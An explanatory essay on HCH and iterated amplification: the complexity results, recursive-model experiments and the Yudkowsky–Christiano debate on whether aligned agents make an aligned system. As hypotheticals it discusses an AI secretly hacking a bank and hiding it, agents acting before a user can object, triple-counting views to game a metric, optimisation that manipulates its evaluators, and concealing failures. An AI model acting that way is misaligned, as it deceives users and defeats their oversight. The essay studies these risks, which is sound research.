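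The critic answered that writing a question down in English already loses something. In research on ideas such as knowledge or goal-directedness, it's easy to produce a precise definition that fits the English word but misses the idea that prompted the research. The critic added that a manager at a software company can explain a whole problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it up, and the developers may still build the wrong thing. If the city council sent "Which transit design should we build?" to a hundred teams without mentioning that it wants the lowest cost over thirty years, every team would have to guess what it wanted.

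The defender's reply therefore addresses the danger of a bad first split but not of a badly stated question. The defender was "pretty confident" that a good enough group with its own HCH to consult would find solutions to problems like this within a couple of weeks. The critic objected that an observer can't tell from watching a tree whether it is asking the right questions without already knowing what they are. The group could ask the tree which questions to ask, but the people in the tree would have to know how to answer that, and so would the people in its subtrees. If the answer to every difficulty is that the people in the tree will handle it, the critic argued, the scheme depends on a long list of abilities that nobody has written down.

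The defender agreed that such a list exists and saw it as the reason for using people, since anyone who could write out all the requirements in advance would hardly need people. The critic accepted that unaided human thinking has the same weakness, because someone who reflects on a problem for years may also miss the important question and never find out. The relevant comparison is therefore between what the tree misses and what the same people would miss if they had a very long time to think together.

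The defender was less sure about iterated amplification, where it is impractical to set up a scientific community for every question. Forwarding the question whole is also less useful there. If H passes it unchanged to several copies of A[n], each copy gives an answer A[n] could already give, so a model that learns from those answers improves little on the previous round. To make progress, H has to split the question at some point, or at least ask the copies something new about it.

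## What can a tree of such agents compute?

For some problems, a parent can put everything a child needs into the question. "What is 3 × 5019?" came close. If every question in a tree is like this, there are proofs that the tree could solve nearly everything a computer could, even when each agent does very little. But the proofs assume that the agents already know which questions to ask.

### P, PSPACE, EXP and R

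Complexity theory groups yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the question. A problem is in P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in PSPACE if some program solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP, also called EXPTIME, allows an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ. R sets no limit on time or memory, but the program must eventually stop with the right answer.

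Each class contains the one before it, as Minea (2019) explains for P, PSPACE and EXP. A program that takes n³ steps can't fill more than about n³ cells of memory. A program with little memory can't run for very long without repeating itself. For example, 100 bits of memory can hold only 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different contents, and a program that returns to the same contents at the same point in its instructions is stuck in a loop. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE contains problems outside P, and that EXP contains problems outside PSPACE.

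In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger treats the human, H, as a polynomial-time program, so one agent alone can solve exactly the problems in P. A tree reaches a larger class if, for every problem in that class, H has some strategy that makes the tree's answers correct. Hubinger also assumes training works perfectly, so the model gives exactly the answers the strategy implies.

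### A formula that splits without loss

Take the statement "For all x there is a y such that x XOR y", where x and y can each be true or false, and XOR means that exactly one of them is true. The statement is true, since y can always be the opposite of x. A tree can establish this by trying every combination:

| Node | Question it sees | When it replies yes | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | For all x, is there a y such that x XOR y? | Both children reply yes | Yes |
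| Child | x is false. Is there a y such that x XOR y? | Either child replies yes | Yes |
| Child | x is true. Is there a y such that x XOR y? | Either child replies yes | Yes |
| Grandchild | x is false and y is false. Is x XOR y true? | Exactly one is true | No |
| Grandchild | x is false and y is true. Is x XOR y true? | Exactly one is true | Yes |
| Grandchild | x is true and y is false. Is x XOR y true? | Exactly one is true | Yes |
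| Grandchild | x is true and y is true. Is x XOR y true? | Exactly one is true | No |

Each question includes the values chosen so far, so no node needs anything more from its parent. A grandchild doesn't know whether its parent needs one yes or two, but its answer would be the same either way. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives "There is a y such that for all x, x XOR y", which is false because no single y is the opposite of both values of x. The tree for this statement has the same four questions and answers at the bottom, and differs only in how the nodes above combine them. *14.4. PSPACE-Complete Problems*, from a set of university lecture notes, uses the same pair of statements in slightly different notation.

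It's easy to mix up the order of "for every" and "there is" in ordinary language. "For every level of demand there is a fare that covers the costs" is much weaker than "There is a fare that covers the costs at every level of demand", and a city that has to fix its fare in advance needs the stronger one. If the root asks about the weaker one, the city may lose money even if every node below answers perfectly.

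A formula with 50 variables needs a tree 51 levels deep, with about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ nodes, but each node has only a small job. It takes the formula and the values assigned so far, tries both values of the next variable, and combines the two replies. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can translate any problem in PSPACE into one of these formulas in polynomial time. The root can therefore translate the problem, and the tree can evaluate the resulting formula.

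A tree of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE if its workspaces are also polynomial in size. A single computer could evaluate the whole tree one branch at a time, storing only the workspaces between the root and the current node, which takes a polynomial amount of memory.

Hubinger's own proof for PSPACE uses a chain of agents instead of a branching tree. The chain simulates a Turing machine, a simple standard model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short table of rules. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, whether it moves one cell, and the machine's next state. Each agent receives the state and the entire tape, carries out one step, and sends the result to the next agent as a new question. When the machine stops, the last agent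 replies with the verdict, and every agent above repeats it. Every agent has the full context, but the chain can be as long as the computation, which could mean more than 10³⁰ agents for a tape of 100 binary cells.

### What is in cell i at time t?

A program in EXP may fill an exponential number of tape cells, too many for any one agent to read. Hubinger at first proved only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. A commenter sketched a way to reach EXP, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar argument, published a full proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). In that proof, each agent answers a question about one cell at one time step, and no agent sees the whole tape.

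Suppose that when the machine is in state A and reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves right. An agent receives the question, "What is in cell 7 at time 1,001?" It asks what was in cells 6, 7 and 8 at time 1,000, and whether the head was on any of them. If the head was on cell 7 in state A and the cell held a 1, the agent replies that the cell now holds a 0 and the head has moved right. If the head was somewhere else, cell 7 hasn't changed and the agent repeats the old symbol. Three cells are enough because the head moves at most one cell per step. The children then ask about time 999, and so on back to time 0, when the contents of the tape are known.

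Hubinger numbers the cells relative to the head, so the root can ask for the machine's final state without knowing where the head ended up. One line of the published strategy has a small error, because for the cell the head has just left, the agent returns the symbol that was there before the head wrote on it. The agent already knows which rule applied, so it can return the new symbol instead, and with that change the proof works.

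These questions stay short because large numbers can be written in few digits. Nobody could run a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but any time within it can be written in at most 31 digits. The number of agents grows faster than the number of steps. If each agent asks three questions, tracing back 20 steps takes about 5.2 billion agents, although there are only 441 different questions among them. Storing and reusing answers, as Ought planned to do, would remove nearly all of this work, but HCH itself doesn't limit how much work is repeated.

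EXP is also the upper limit of what weak HCH can compute with questions of polynomial length. There are only exponentially many such questions, so a computer could answer all of them in exponential time and store the answers in a table.

The agents in these proofs are less isolated than the grandchild in the multiplication example. Every question in the formula tree includes the whole formula, and every question in Hubinger's proof for EXP begins with the original problem. The agents can't see one another's work, but they don't need to, because fixed rules determine exactly which earlier results matter to each question. The analyst in the transit example had no such rule to show that the type of tunnel lining would matter to the cost comparison.

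### One step of any program

Some computations take so many steps that even the step number won't fit in a question. If a program runs for 2 to the power 2⁶⁰ steps, the number of its last step has about 10¹⁸ binary digits. Pointers solve this because agents no longer have to number anything.

The tape can be stored as two lists, one for the cells on each side of the head, each starting with the cell nearest the head. An agent might receive "State A, symbol 1, left list [#4], right list [#9]", where #4 and #9 are pointers. Under the rule above, it makes a new left list that consists of a 0 followed by [#4]. Then it opens #9 to read only the next symbol and a pointer to the remaining cells, and passes the resulting state, symbol and lists to the next agent. The message never grows, however long the tape becomes. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses this method to show that strong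 HCH reaches R. Memory that all the agents can read and write would work equally well.

Ought had made the same point using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. Some universal machines need only four states and six symbols, so an agent would face at most 24 situations, or under 5 bits. Even the strictest low-bandwidth overseer can take in about 27 bits, which is more than enough. Without pointers, an overseer with 10⁸ possible inputs could never answer more than 10⁸ different questions, no matter how many copies worked on them.

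Some current language-model systems handle long texts in a similar way. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) treat a long prompt as part of the model's environment, so the model doesn't have to read it all at once.

### Language models with short memories

A language model that reasons step by step normally keeps every step in its context, so a model with polynomial context can take only a polynomial number of steps. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) let the model mark where a piece of reasoning begins and what it concluded. The system then deletes the reasoning and keeps the conclusion. They proved that this expands what a model can compute with polynomial context from P to PSPACE.

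They also trained small models on quantified formulas like the XOR example, with between 3 and 10 variables. The model that deleted its finished work answered every test formula correctly. A model that kept everything got only around 70 per cent right when formulas had seven or more variables. At ten variables, the longest text the model had to process at once was 649 tokens (words or parts of words) with deletion and 151,661 without.

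Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a setup closer to weak HCH, in which a model calls itself, solves each subtask in a fresh context, and passes only the answer back. With polynomial context and unlimited depth, such models can solve any problem in EXP. With a fixed number of levels, they can solve only problems in PSPACE, which a single model can also solve by summarising its own notes. These limits also hold for more elaborate ways of organising the calls. The tree's advantage over one agent with a notebook of the same size therefore comes entirely from its depth.

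In one experiment, these researchers used Go on a 4 × 4 board. A parent sends a position to a child, which replies only "Win" or "Lose". The answer depends on the position alone, so the child needs no other context. The recursive model reproduced the correct search in 91.8 per cent of test positions, with at most 54 tokens in context at a time. A model that kept the whole search in context needed up to 16,356 tokens and did so in 73.4 per cent. When the searches were longer than any in training, the recursive model's score fell to 38.5 per cent and the other model's to 1.0 per cent. For a separate set of logic puzzles, however, the researchers put the original problem at the start of every call, so that every subtask included the overall goal.

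Seeing less can even help a model learn. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with the full text in view may learn a shortcut, such as copying an intermediate result if it always equals the final answer in training. A model that never sees that result has to learn the real method, which keeps working on unfamiliar problems. This argument requires the right answer to depend only on the subproblem's description, which was not the case for the two transit cities.

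In both sets of experiments, the researchers wrote the algorithm, ran it, and trained the models on a record of its steps. The models learned to follow a good way of splitting the problem without having to discover it.

### Running a program and finding one

The complexity results share this gap. Hubinger's definition requires only that each problem have some strategy that works, and there may be no single strategy that works for every problem, just as no single y worked for every x. With a universal machine, the agents can follow the same rules for every problem, but someone still has to write the right program on its tape. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought made the same distinction when he presented factored cognition in 2018. If the agents fail at some problem, he said, it will be because they can't come up with the necessary program by combining short tasks, not because they can't run it.

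A commenter on Hubinger's post gave the extreme example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem. It runs in constant time, so the task is in P, but for centuries nobody could have written the program.

Another commenter objected that P poorly describes what people can compute. A person can solve small cases of a logic puzzle that becomes very hard as it grows, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. Hubinger replied that the proofs are probably best read as something like analogies that help show how powerful each proposal is in theory.

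A tree can find an answer that nobody knows how to look for, as long as the agents can recognise it. For example, a proof that is 1,000 characters long, in an alphabet of 30 symbols, is one of about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts. A tree with 1,000 levels of branching and 30 children per node can try them all, using a simple program to check each one. So with unlimited agents, HCH will find any proof that a program can check. Stuhlmüller was willing to rely on extremely large computations because distillation would replace them with fast models.

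Go offers some support for this. A program can search a few moves ahead, train a network to predict the result of the search, and then search again with the better network. But in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, the early AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go define success clearly. Without a clear measure of success, he argued, amplification can achieve only what the original agent could by thinking indefinitely. Christiano agreed but didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time. In the transit example, nobody has a program that can recognise the best design, so trying every possible design wouldn't identify it.

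Stuhlmüller mainly suggested using the tree to plan its own work. A node can first ask one child, "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask another child to carry out that approach. It can also ask how best to look for an approach. If planning is easier than solving, this could help a great deal.

### A problem halfway through a textbook

Stuhlmüller thought that problems people take a long time to learn to solve would be especially hard for such a system. His example was an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By that point, a reader has worked through many simpler exercises and built up concepts and a feel for what to try. A group of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace all this with something written down.

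One exercise of roughly this kind is to show that if T is a 7 × 7 matrix of real numbers and I is the identity matrix, then T² + T + I is not nilpotent, which means that no power of it is zero. Because 7 is odd, there is a nonzero vector v that T multiplies by a real number λ. Then T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is therefore at least ¾. Each time the matrix is applied, it multiplies v by this same positive number, so the result is never zero.

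Someone who has never heard of matrices can check that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, and a node could receive that as its whole question. But the solution depends on thinking of v, which is what the earlier exercises teach. A node can look up what "nilpotent" means and still not know that v is worth asking about.

Stuhlmüller didn't claim to know how a tree would manage, but he suggested translating the relevant parts of the book into large structures that spell out what each statement means, so that nodes could ask whether one statement implies another. He acknowledged that this resembles an older style of AI, in which programmers tried to write out knowledge as explicit rules and mostly failed. He thought the advantage this time was being able to accept methods that require exponential amounts of computation.

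One writer discussed the matrix exercise in a long series of posts on factored cognition. While working on the series, the writer became more confident that Ought would not show people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook under conditions like those of strong HCH, with each person new to the subject and limited to 30 minutes. The writer would have put the probability at 50 to 60 per cent before starting, and ended at 85 per cent.

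### One hour against a hundred years

The same writer compared a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both split problems into subproblems, so splitting doesn't explain the difference between them. The person with an hour has one big advantage because the tree immediately and fully answers any subquestion that isn't too hard, while the lone thinker may make only slight progress on each. But the lone thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and can use each answer to improve the next question.

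To show why this matters, the writer supposed that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so that after t questions

understanding = (1 + c)ᵗ

times what it was at the start. Suppose the person with an hour asks 20 questions and gains 10 per cent from each. Understanding grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If the lone thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each question, the two are level after about 19,000 questions. After a million, the lone thinker's understanding has grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. Nobody should take that figure literally, since understanding surely doesn't grow at a constant rate for a century. But the model does explain how slow progress can win if it continues for long enough.

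The writer also used this model to argue against Stuhlmüller's suggestion of asking the tree for an approach. If good questions come from the answers to earlier ones, choosing the whole approach in advance may be about as hard as solving the problem.

The tree can do more than this argument implies. An agent that runs out of time can write down what it has learned and pass the question on with its notes. A hundred years is about 877,000 hours, so a chain of that many agents, with an hour each, could alternate between asking and answering for as long as the lone thinker does. Ought lists this kind of relay among its basic designs. The limit is then how much the notes can hold. If each agent spends 15 minutes reading at 250 words a minute, everything the previous agents understood has to fit into 3,750 words, apart from what the agent can look up by pointer.

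The writer treats this need to turn thoughts into words and back again as a separate handicap, and it's probably the more serious of the two. Some skills come only from seeing many examples, and an agent can't learn them from notes in an hour. An agent may also leave out something that turns out to matter more than the answer it was asked for. For example, one of the main ideas in the writer's own series probably started as a footnote.

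### Hessian-free optimisation and general relativity

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something a system like this couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of its error. Training can go faster if it also accounts for how the slope changes, but for a network with a million weights, the table of these changes (the Hessian) has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing out the table, for instance by measuring the slope at two nearby points and using the difference.

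In Yudkowsky's challenge, each agent lives for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and is clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, unless they were running a program for a much more intelligent AI without understanding it, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He chose Hessian-free optimisation because he could see no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. Second derivatives can be compared to acceleration, but he thought that someone with no real grasp of calculus couldn't use the method, let alone invent it. He also worried about what such a system would do with abilities that none of its agents understood, which is a question about intent more than computing power.

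Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run an experiment. This particular one wasn't feasible because inventing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning, but he thought a system could do things that looked even harder to him. He wanted to know in advance what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He thought they disagreed about how far people can split up thinking, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

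This is a reasonable way to resolve the disagreement, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question. Universality doesn't help, because Yudkowsky ruled out a tree that runs a more intelligent program. An agent who knows algebra could check the method on a simple case. For the function 3w², the slope is 6w, and comparing the slopes at w and w + 0.1 gives (6(w + 0.1) − 6w) / 0.1 = 6, which is correct. But the agent would still need a reason to make the comparison.

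Christiano's guess that a tree with ten levels might get from no calculus to general relativity faces the same difficulty. The amount of labour is certainly plausible, since the tree's three million years of work is what 12,000 people would do between Newton's first work on calculus in the 1660s and Einstein's theory in 1915. But those people could spend years learning what others had already discovered, while nobody in the tree has more than a day. Cousin_it asked what people at the different levels would do with their day, and Christiano didn't reply.

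The person at the root would start the day knowing no calculus and have only that day to turn ten answers into a theory. Pointers make this easier, because the root could return a pointer to a long derivation that many agents below had assembled. The tree would then have produced general relativity, but the person who asked for it would not have time to learn the mathematics needed to follow it.

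## Does good intent in each agent carry over to the whole tree?

If a tree can produce a design that nobody in it understands, nobody in it can judge what the design will do, so the result may be harmful even if everyone in it wants to help. Alignment researchers call an agent aligned if, roughly, it is trying to do what its user wants. In 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about when a group of aligned agents is itself aligned.

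### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* begins with the point that a system can be misaligned even if all its parts are aligned, which Yudkowsky expected he and Christiano would both accept. Yudkowsky's example is a group of good people who have learned to operate the parts of a Turing machine. If the program on the tape happens to design a weapon, their goodness doesn't prevent it, because none of them knows what the symbols mean.

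The philosopher John Searle had used a similar scene to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. Searle concluded that nothing there understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it even though the person doesn't. If so, the person's wishes needn't affect what the room does either, such as which dishes it chooses when ordering dinner in Chinese.

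Yudkowsky then argues that an agent's good intent can guide only what the agent understands. A node that wants to protect a city can reject a plan it recognises as dangerous, but it won't recognise the danger if the plan arrives as a column of numbers. He also argues that each node in Christiano's tree understands very little. When he asked what a large tree would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". On his argument, the nodes' good intentions can't steer the whole tree, because no node sees which actions have which consequences.

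Letting people depart from the rules wouldn't solve this, because they would have to know when to do it. Yudkowsky's test case for what a tree could invent is Hessian-free optimisation. Someone who doesn't understand it can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* has a more ordinary example. YouTube wants more revenue, and one group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what that goal is for, counts every view three times, so the reported views triple but revenue stays the same.

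The Turing machine is a counterexample to the claim that any group of aligned agents is aligned, but it doesn't show that every such group will go wrong. One reader of the exchange pointed out that companies do things no single employee could do and are usually only moderately misaligned. The reader attributed this to executives having a fairly good idea of the whole picture, even if they lack the details. The root of an HCH tree has some of this overview, since it sees the original question and the main replies. But it may not be able to understand the replies, and the nodes below it see even less. Yudkowsky asked for a narrower assumption that is actually true and would imply that the whole is aligned.

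### Specific optimisation pressures

Christiano accepts that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. But he replies in the same exchange that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures rather than happening "magically". These pressures are processes that search many possibilities for whatever does best on some measure. In the YouTube example, the pressure is the search for anything that raises the count. People who simply add up costs and report the total may get it wrong, but they aren't searching for a harmful result.

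Christiano's plan is to start with weak agents that aren't doing any harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. By induction, if the first agents are safe and each round preserves safety, the system stays safe after any number of rounds. The difficult part is combining the agents safely. Christiano concedes that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation together, for instance by searching for whatever wins their own approval. Yudkowsky expected such a search to end up manipulating the people who give the approval.

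The reply also relies on a narrow meaning of alignment. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Wei Dai, 2018), Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user considers this wrong. Christiano counted this, like other misunderstandings, as a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful and keeping the user in control, if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. On this view, a tree whose nodes see too little may make many mistakes and still be aligned. That makes Christiano's claim easier to defend, but his argument then does little to rule out mistakes like the city building the wrong transit system because an analyst asked a bad question.

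One commenter objected that pressure towards misalignment obviously exists, since even human employees have aims of their own. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove this pressure and hadn't claimed to have done so. He named three sources of it that he was still struggling with. People in the tree may deliberately use powerful optimisation to stay competitive and then fail to control it. Some ideas may spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. People may also turn harmful by chance or through an attack, which is the risk behind his argument for small inputs.

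### Why decomposition matters to intent

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can decompose cognitive work. The answer affects the tree's intent as well as its ability. If a problem needs an insight that nobody can break into steps, the tree can instead run a brute-force search and keep the candidate that its evaluators rate highest. But a search that powerful may find a candidate that exploits a weakness in the evaluators. People can still use the search safely if they can split the evaluation into small steps that resist such attacks.

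He makes a similar argument about theories that predict well for reasons nobody understands. Such a theory might contain a process with its own aims. To cause trouble, that process would have to reason about how to subvert the tree, so the tree could detect it as long as people can divide up the work of understanding that reasoning.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument worried that people with very short tasks would become "human transistors", running an intelligence that none of them understood. The commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists could safely make any kind of intellectual progress if each had a week, because a newcomer could spend a day or two absorbing earlier work and the rest adding to it. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years of labour in total, could match even one scientist with a week unless they became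 transistors. Christiano replied that a tree can divide knowledge as well as work. For example, different people could be responsible for different conditions that a theory must satisfy. Both positions rest on intuition, but they suggest a rough rule that good intent is more likely to carry over if each person has time to understand the current state of the project.

To show that the tree can't work, Yudkowsky would need an important task that people can't split into steps they understand, so that a tree could do it only by running something opaque. His Turing machine example shows that a tree can run something opaque, but not that any important task requires it. Christiano needs a way to combine agents and an argument that it never introduces harmful optimisation. The FAQ, which he endorsed, calls this an open question.

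Christiano later tried to state more exactly what would have to be true. *Towards formalizing universality* defines a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano believes the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has it. The intuition is that if the tree knows whatever a process inside it knows, the process can't hide a harmful plan from it. However, defining the property doesn't show that HCH has it.

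Experiments might also have narrowed the disagreement. In 2018, Christiano predicted that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people splitting up hard tasks. When a reader followed up two years later, Christiano said that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and that it had been on easier questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also questioned whether the tree would be worth building even if people could check each step. He argued that if they knew which properties of a single step add up to intelligence and alignment in the whole, they would know enough to build an aligned AI directly. Someone who wants an aeroplane doesn't build birds and join them into ever larger platforms. The checks would also have to cover thinking that people can't put into words, such as the intuition a player develops by playing Go.

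This seems too strong as an argument about safety alone. A mathematician can confirm a theorem by checking each line of its proof against the rules of logic, even though those rules don't tell anyone how to find the proof. Perhaps people could check good intent in the same way without knowing how to build something intelligent. But nobody has written down comparable rules for good intent, and whether a step is harmless may depend on what another node will do with the result, whereas the validity of a line in a proof doesn't depend on how later lines use it.

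### The user's values and the best action

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders gives an example of a split that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A node receives the question "What action does the user want me to take?" It asks one child "What are the user's values?" and passes the reply to another child with the question "What action is best according to these values?" Saunders objects that this produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, and the model may be wrong.

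Suppose a council wants to know where to run a new tram line. The child that describes the council's values reports that the council wants low costs and short journeys. By that standard, a route through the old market scores 10 and a route around it scores 8. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the council also wants to keep the market, in which case the route through it would be worth −20. Asking the council first would settle whether it does, but the delay would take 1 point off the score.

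| Choice | Score if the reported values are exactly right | Average score if there is a 20 per cent chance that they omit the market |
|---|---|---|
| Build through the market | 10 | 4 |
| Build around the market | 8 | 8 |
| Ask the council, then build | 9 | 8.6 |

Asking first is the best choice on average. But the child that chooses the action has only the reported values, so it sees the scores in the middle column and picks the market route. By that standard, asking the council wastes a point, because no reply from the council can change the values in the question. Signing the contracts before the council can object might even score higher. Christiano describes a node that works backwards from a set of values and ends up planning to keep "this meddlesome human" from stopping it. He says a node should notice that such a step is bad, but the question about the best action gives it no reason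 to reject the step.

As with any wrong question, the child can't find the flaw by thinking harder, because the question omits that the values are somebody's estimate, how reliable the estimate is, and that the user can be asked. The child that described the values can't see the flaw either. Its description would be adequate for some purposes, such as predicting which route the council would consider best. It becomes dangerous only when another node treats it as the complete standard for what to do.

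People can miss this even when they have the context. The example comes from Christiano's post on security, and Dai said that he and Saunders had both been confused by it. Dai had assumed that the description of the values would include any uncertainty about them, and that the choice of action would allow for it, because ignoring that uncertainty seemed too obvious a mistake. He guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers were confused too.

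In the discussion with Dai, Christiano said that a better model of the user or gentler optimisation wouldn't make the question reliably safe. He recommended instead telling the child that the values are a best guess about what the user wants and asking it what to do in light of that, which gives the child a reason to check with the user. Similarly, a node that asks for the fastest way to make the user some toast should ask for the pros and cons of that method at the same time. He expected this to require a larger tree for the same performance, but hoped that the trained model would need little extra compute.

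The new wording helps only if the child knows how to act on it. Dai's doubt about splitting up knowledge that people can't explain applies here too, since a corrigible agent has to model the user and weigh the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He gave Dai's post and the surrounding discussion $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to his approach.

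Longer chains make the problem worse. The FAQ acknowledges that if one well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on for 100 layers, the last one will probably have an extremely distorted idea of what the user cares about. Christiano proposes that every agent be very cautious about whether it is helping, and ask when it is unsure. But the child choosing the tram route has no particular reason to be unsure, and in weak HCH it couldn't ask even if it were.

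### Who broke the vase?

A tree could perhaps learn from its failures instead. In the same discussion, Saunders imagined a tree that acts near a vase but lacks the information that vases can break. A node looks up the vase in a database, finds nothing, and carries on. The vase breaks and the tree gets negative feedback. Some process then works out that the tree would have made a better decision if it had had this information, and adds it to the database. Next time the lookup succeeds, and the tree acts more carefully.

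The hard part is working out what was missing. As Dai pointed out, a neural network has an automatic method for this, backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A tree of people has no obvious equivalent. Someone debugging translation software can check whether each intermediate result makes sense because they speak the language. If each node understood only a small part of the decision, nobody may be able to do this for the tree. One node might have chosen a path past the vase, another the speed, and a third might have done the empty lookup. As with the reinforced tunnel, each workspace could look sensible. A slower speed or a different path would also have saved this vase, but knowing that vases break is more likely to protect the next one.

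Saunders suggested starting from the right final answer and working backwards. At each node, someone would ask how the children's replies should have been different, then repeat this for each child. Visiting every node once would take about as much work as the original computation. Dai objected that the node itself might be at fault, or that several different changes might each have fixed the result. Backpropagation deals with this by adjusting everything slightly and trying again, but written answers are harder to adjust slightly. With 20 suspect replies, each of which might or might not need changing, there are about a million combinations to test. Saunders hoped that people's understanding of each step would let them rule out most of these.

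Christiano expected instead to record the broken vase in a store of experiences and rely on the tree to use it in later decisions. He wasn't worried about the computation this would take, since trees can be enormous as long as the model can learn the subtasks about as easily as the whole task. Dai doubted that this condition always holds. For example, a model might learn to predict a property of a molecule much more easily than it could learn the quantum mechanics a tree would use to calculate it. Christiano replied that the tree could use whatever pattern an ordinary learning system would find. Some of those patterns would be opaque and would need their own safety argument.

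The failure of the tram route would be even harder to trace. If the council complained about losing its market, reviewers of the tree would probably find that the description of the council's values left out the market, and add it. But the parent would still ask for the best action according to a list of values, and the next omission would cause the same kind of failure.

People could also try many changes to the tree and keep the ones that lead to better feedback. Christiano called this "scary business" because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. This is the kind of optimisation pressure he wants to keep out of the tree. Making the tree more careful with vases would reduce complaints, but so would making it better at hiding broken ones.

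## Can the parent send enough context down?

If a child sees too little, the obvious remedy is for its parent to tell it more. Ought's tutorial on building such trees out of language models leaves this to whoever writes the question. In Ought's *Asking subquestions*, a prompt tells the model to split a question into two to five parts that "stand alone", so that nobody needs the original question to answer them. For "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", the model wrote subquestions such as "What is creatine?" and "What are the side effects of creatine on cognition?" The code in Ought's *Answering subquestions* then gives each child only its subquestion.

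Whether a question can be answered without more context depends on who is asking. A student with an exam next week and a doctor whose patient has weak kidneys might both ask about creatine and cognition, but they need to hear about different side effects. A parent has to know which of its circumstances matter in order to include them in the question, and it may be asking because it doesn't know. Short questions aren't necessarily simpler either. The long series on factored cognition points out that nobody can judge a line like "y = a·b" without knowing what the letters stand for, and explaining them can take any amount of text.

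A parent that can't pick out what matters could send more and let the child sort through it. The table shows roughly how long a child ten levels below the root would spend reading. The estimates use 10 words for a question, 20 for a purpose, 500 for a workspace and 2,500 for a shared body of background, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| What the child receives | Words | Reading time |
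|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 10 | 2 seconds |
| The question and its purpose | 30 | 7 seconds |
| The question and the ten questions above it | 110 | 26 seconds |
| The question and a pointer to the parent's workspace | About 10, plus 500 if the child opens it | 2 seconds, plus 2 minutes |
| The question and the shared background | 2,510 | 10 minutes |
| The question and all ten workspaces above it | 5,010 | 20 minutes |

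A worker with 15 minutes can't finish reading the ten workspaces. Even when there is time to read more, that time can be better spent on the task itself. In the example of the line's length, a child scored 10 if it knew what the analyst needed and 6 if it didn't. If reading the full context takes time worth 5 points, the informed child scores only 5, which is less than if it had read nothing. The hint that was right 80 per cent of the time raised the average to 8, so if reading it takes time worth 1 point, the child averages 7, which beats both alternatives. So the parent does best to send a short hint, as long as it can work out what the hint should say.

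### The question with its purpose

If the analyst adds "We want the lowest total cost over thirty years" to the cost question, the child can warn that building costs will mislead the city. Stating the purpose also lets the child tell the two transit cities apart, because the other analyst would mention the grant and the private operator.

A purpose is most useful in cases that the parent didn't foresee. The critic of HCH who compared its agents to an owner and a lawyer has worked in several bureaucracies, and reports that junior staff had a lot of freedom in practice. Their bosses couldn't write instructions to cover every odd case, so staff had to make many decisions themselves, as judges do when laws don't settle a case. A child that knows the purpose can make such decisions in its parent's favour. But the critic also thought that most people in failing bureaucracies already meant well,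 and that clean ways of splitting a problem are scarce. Knowing the purpose doesn't supply one. A child that recognises a bad split can only say so in its reply.

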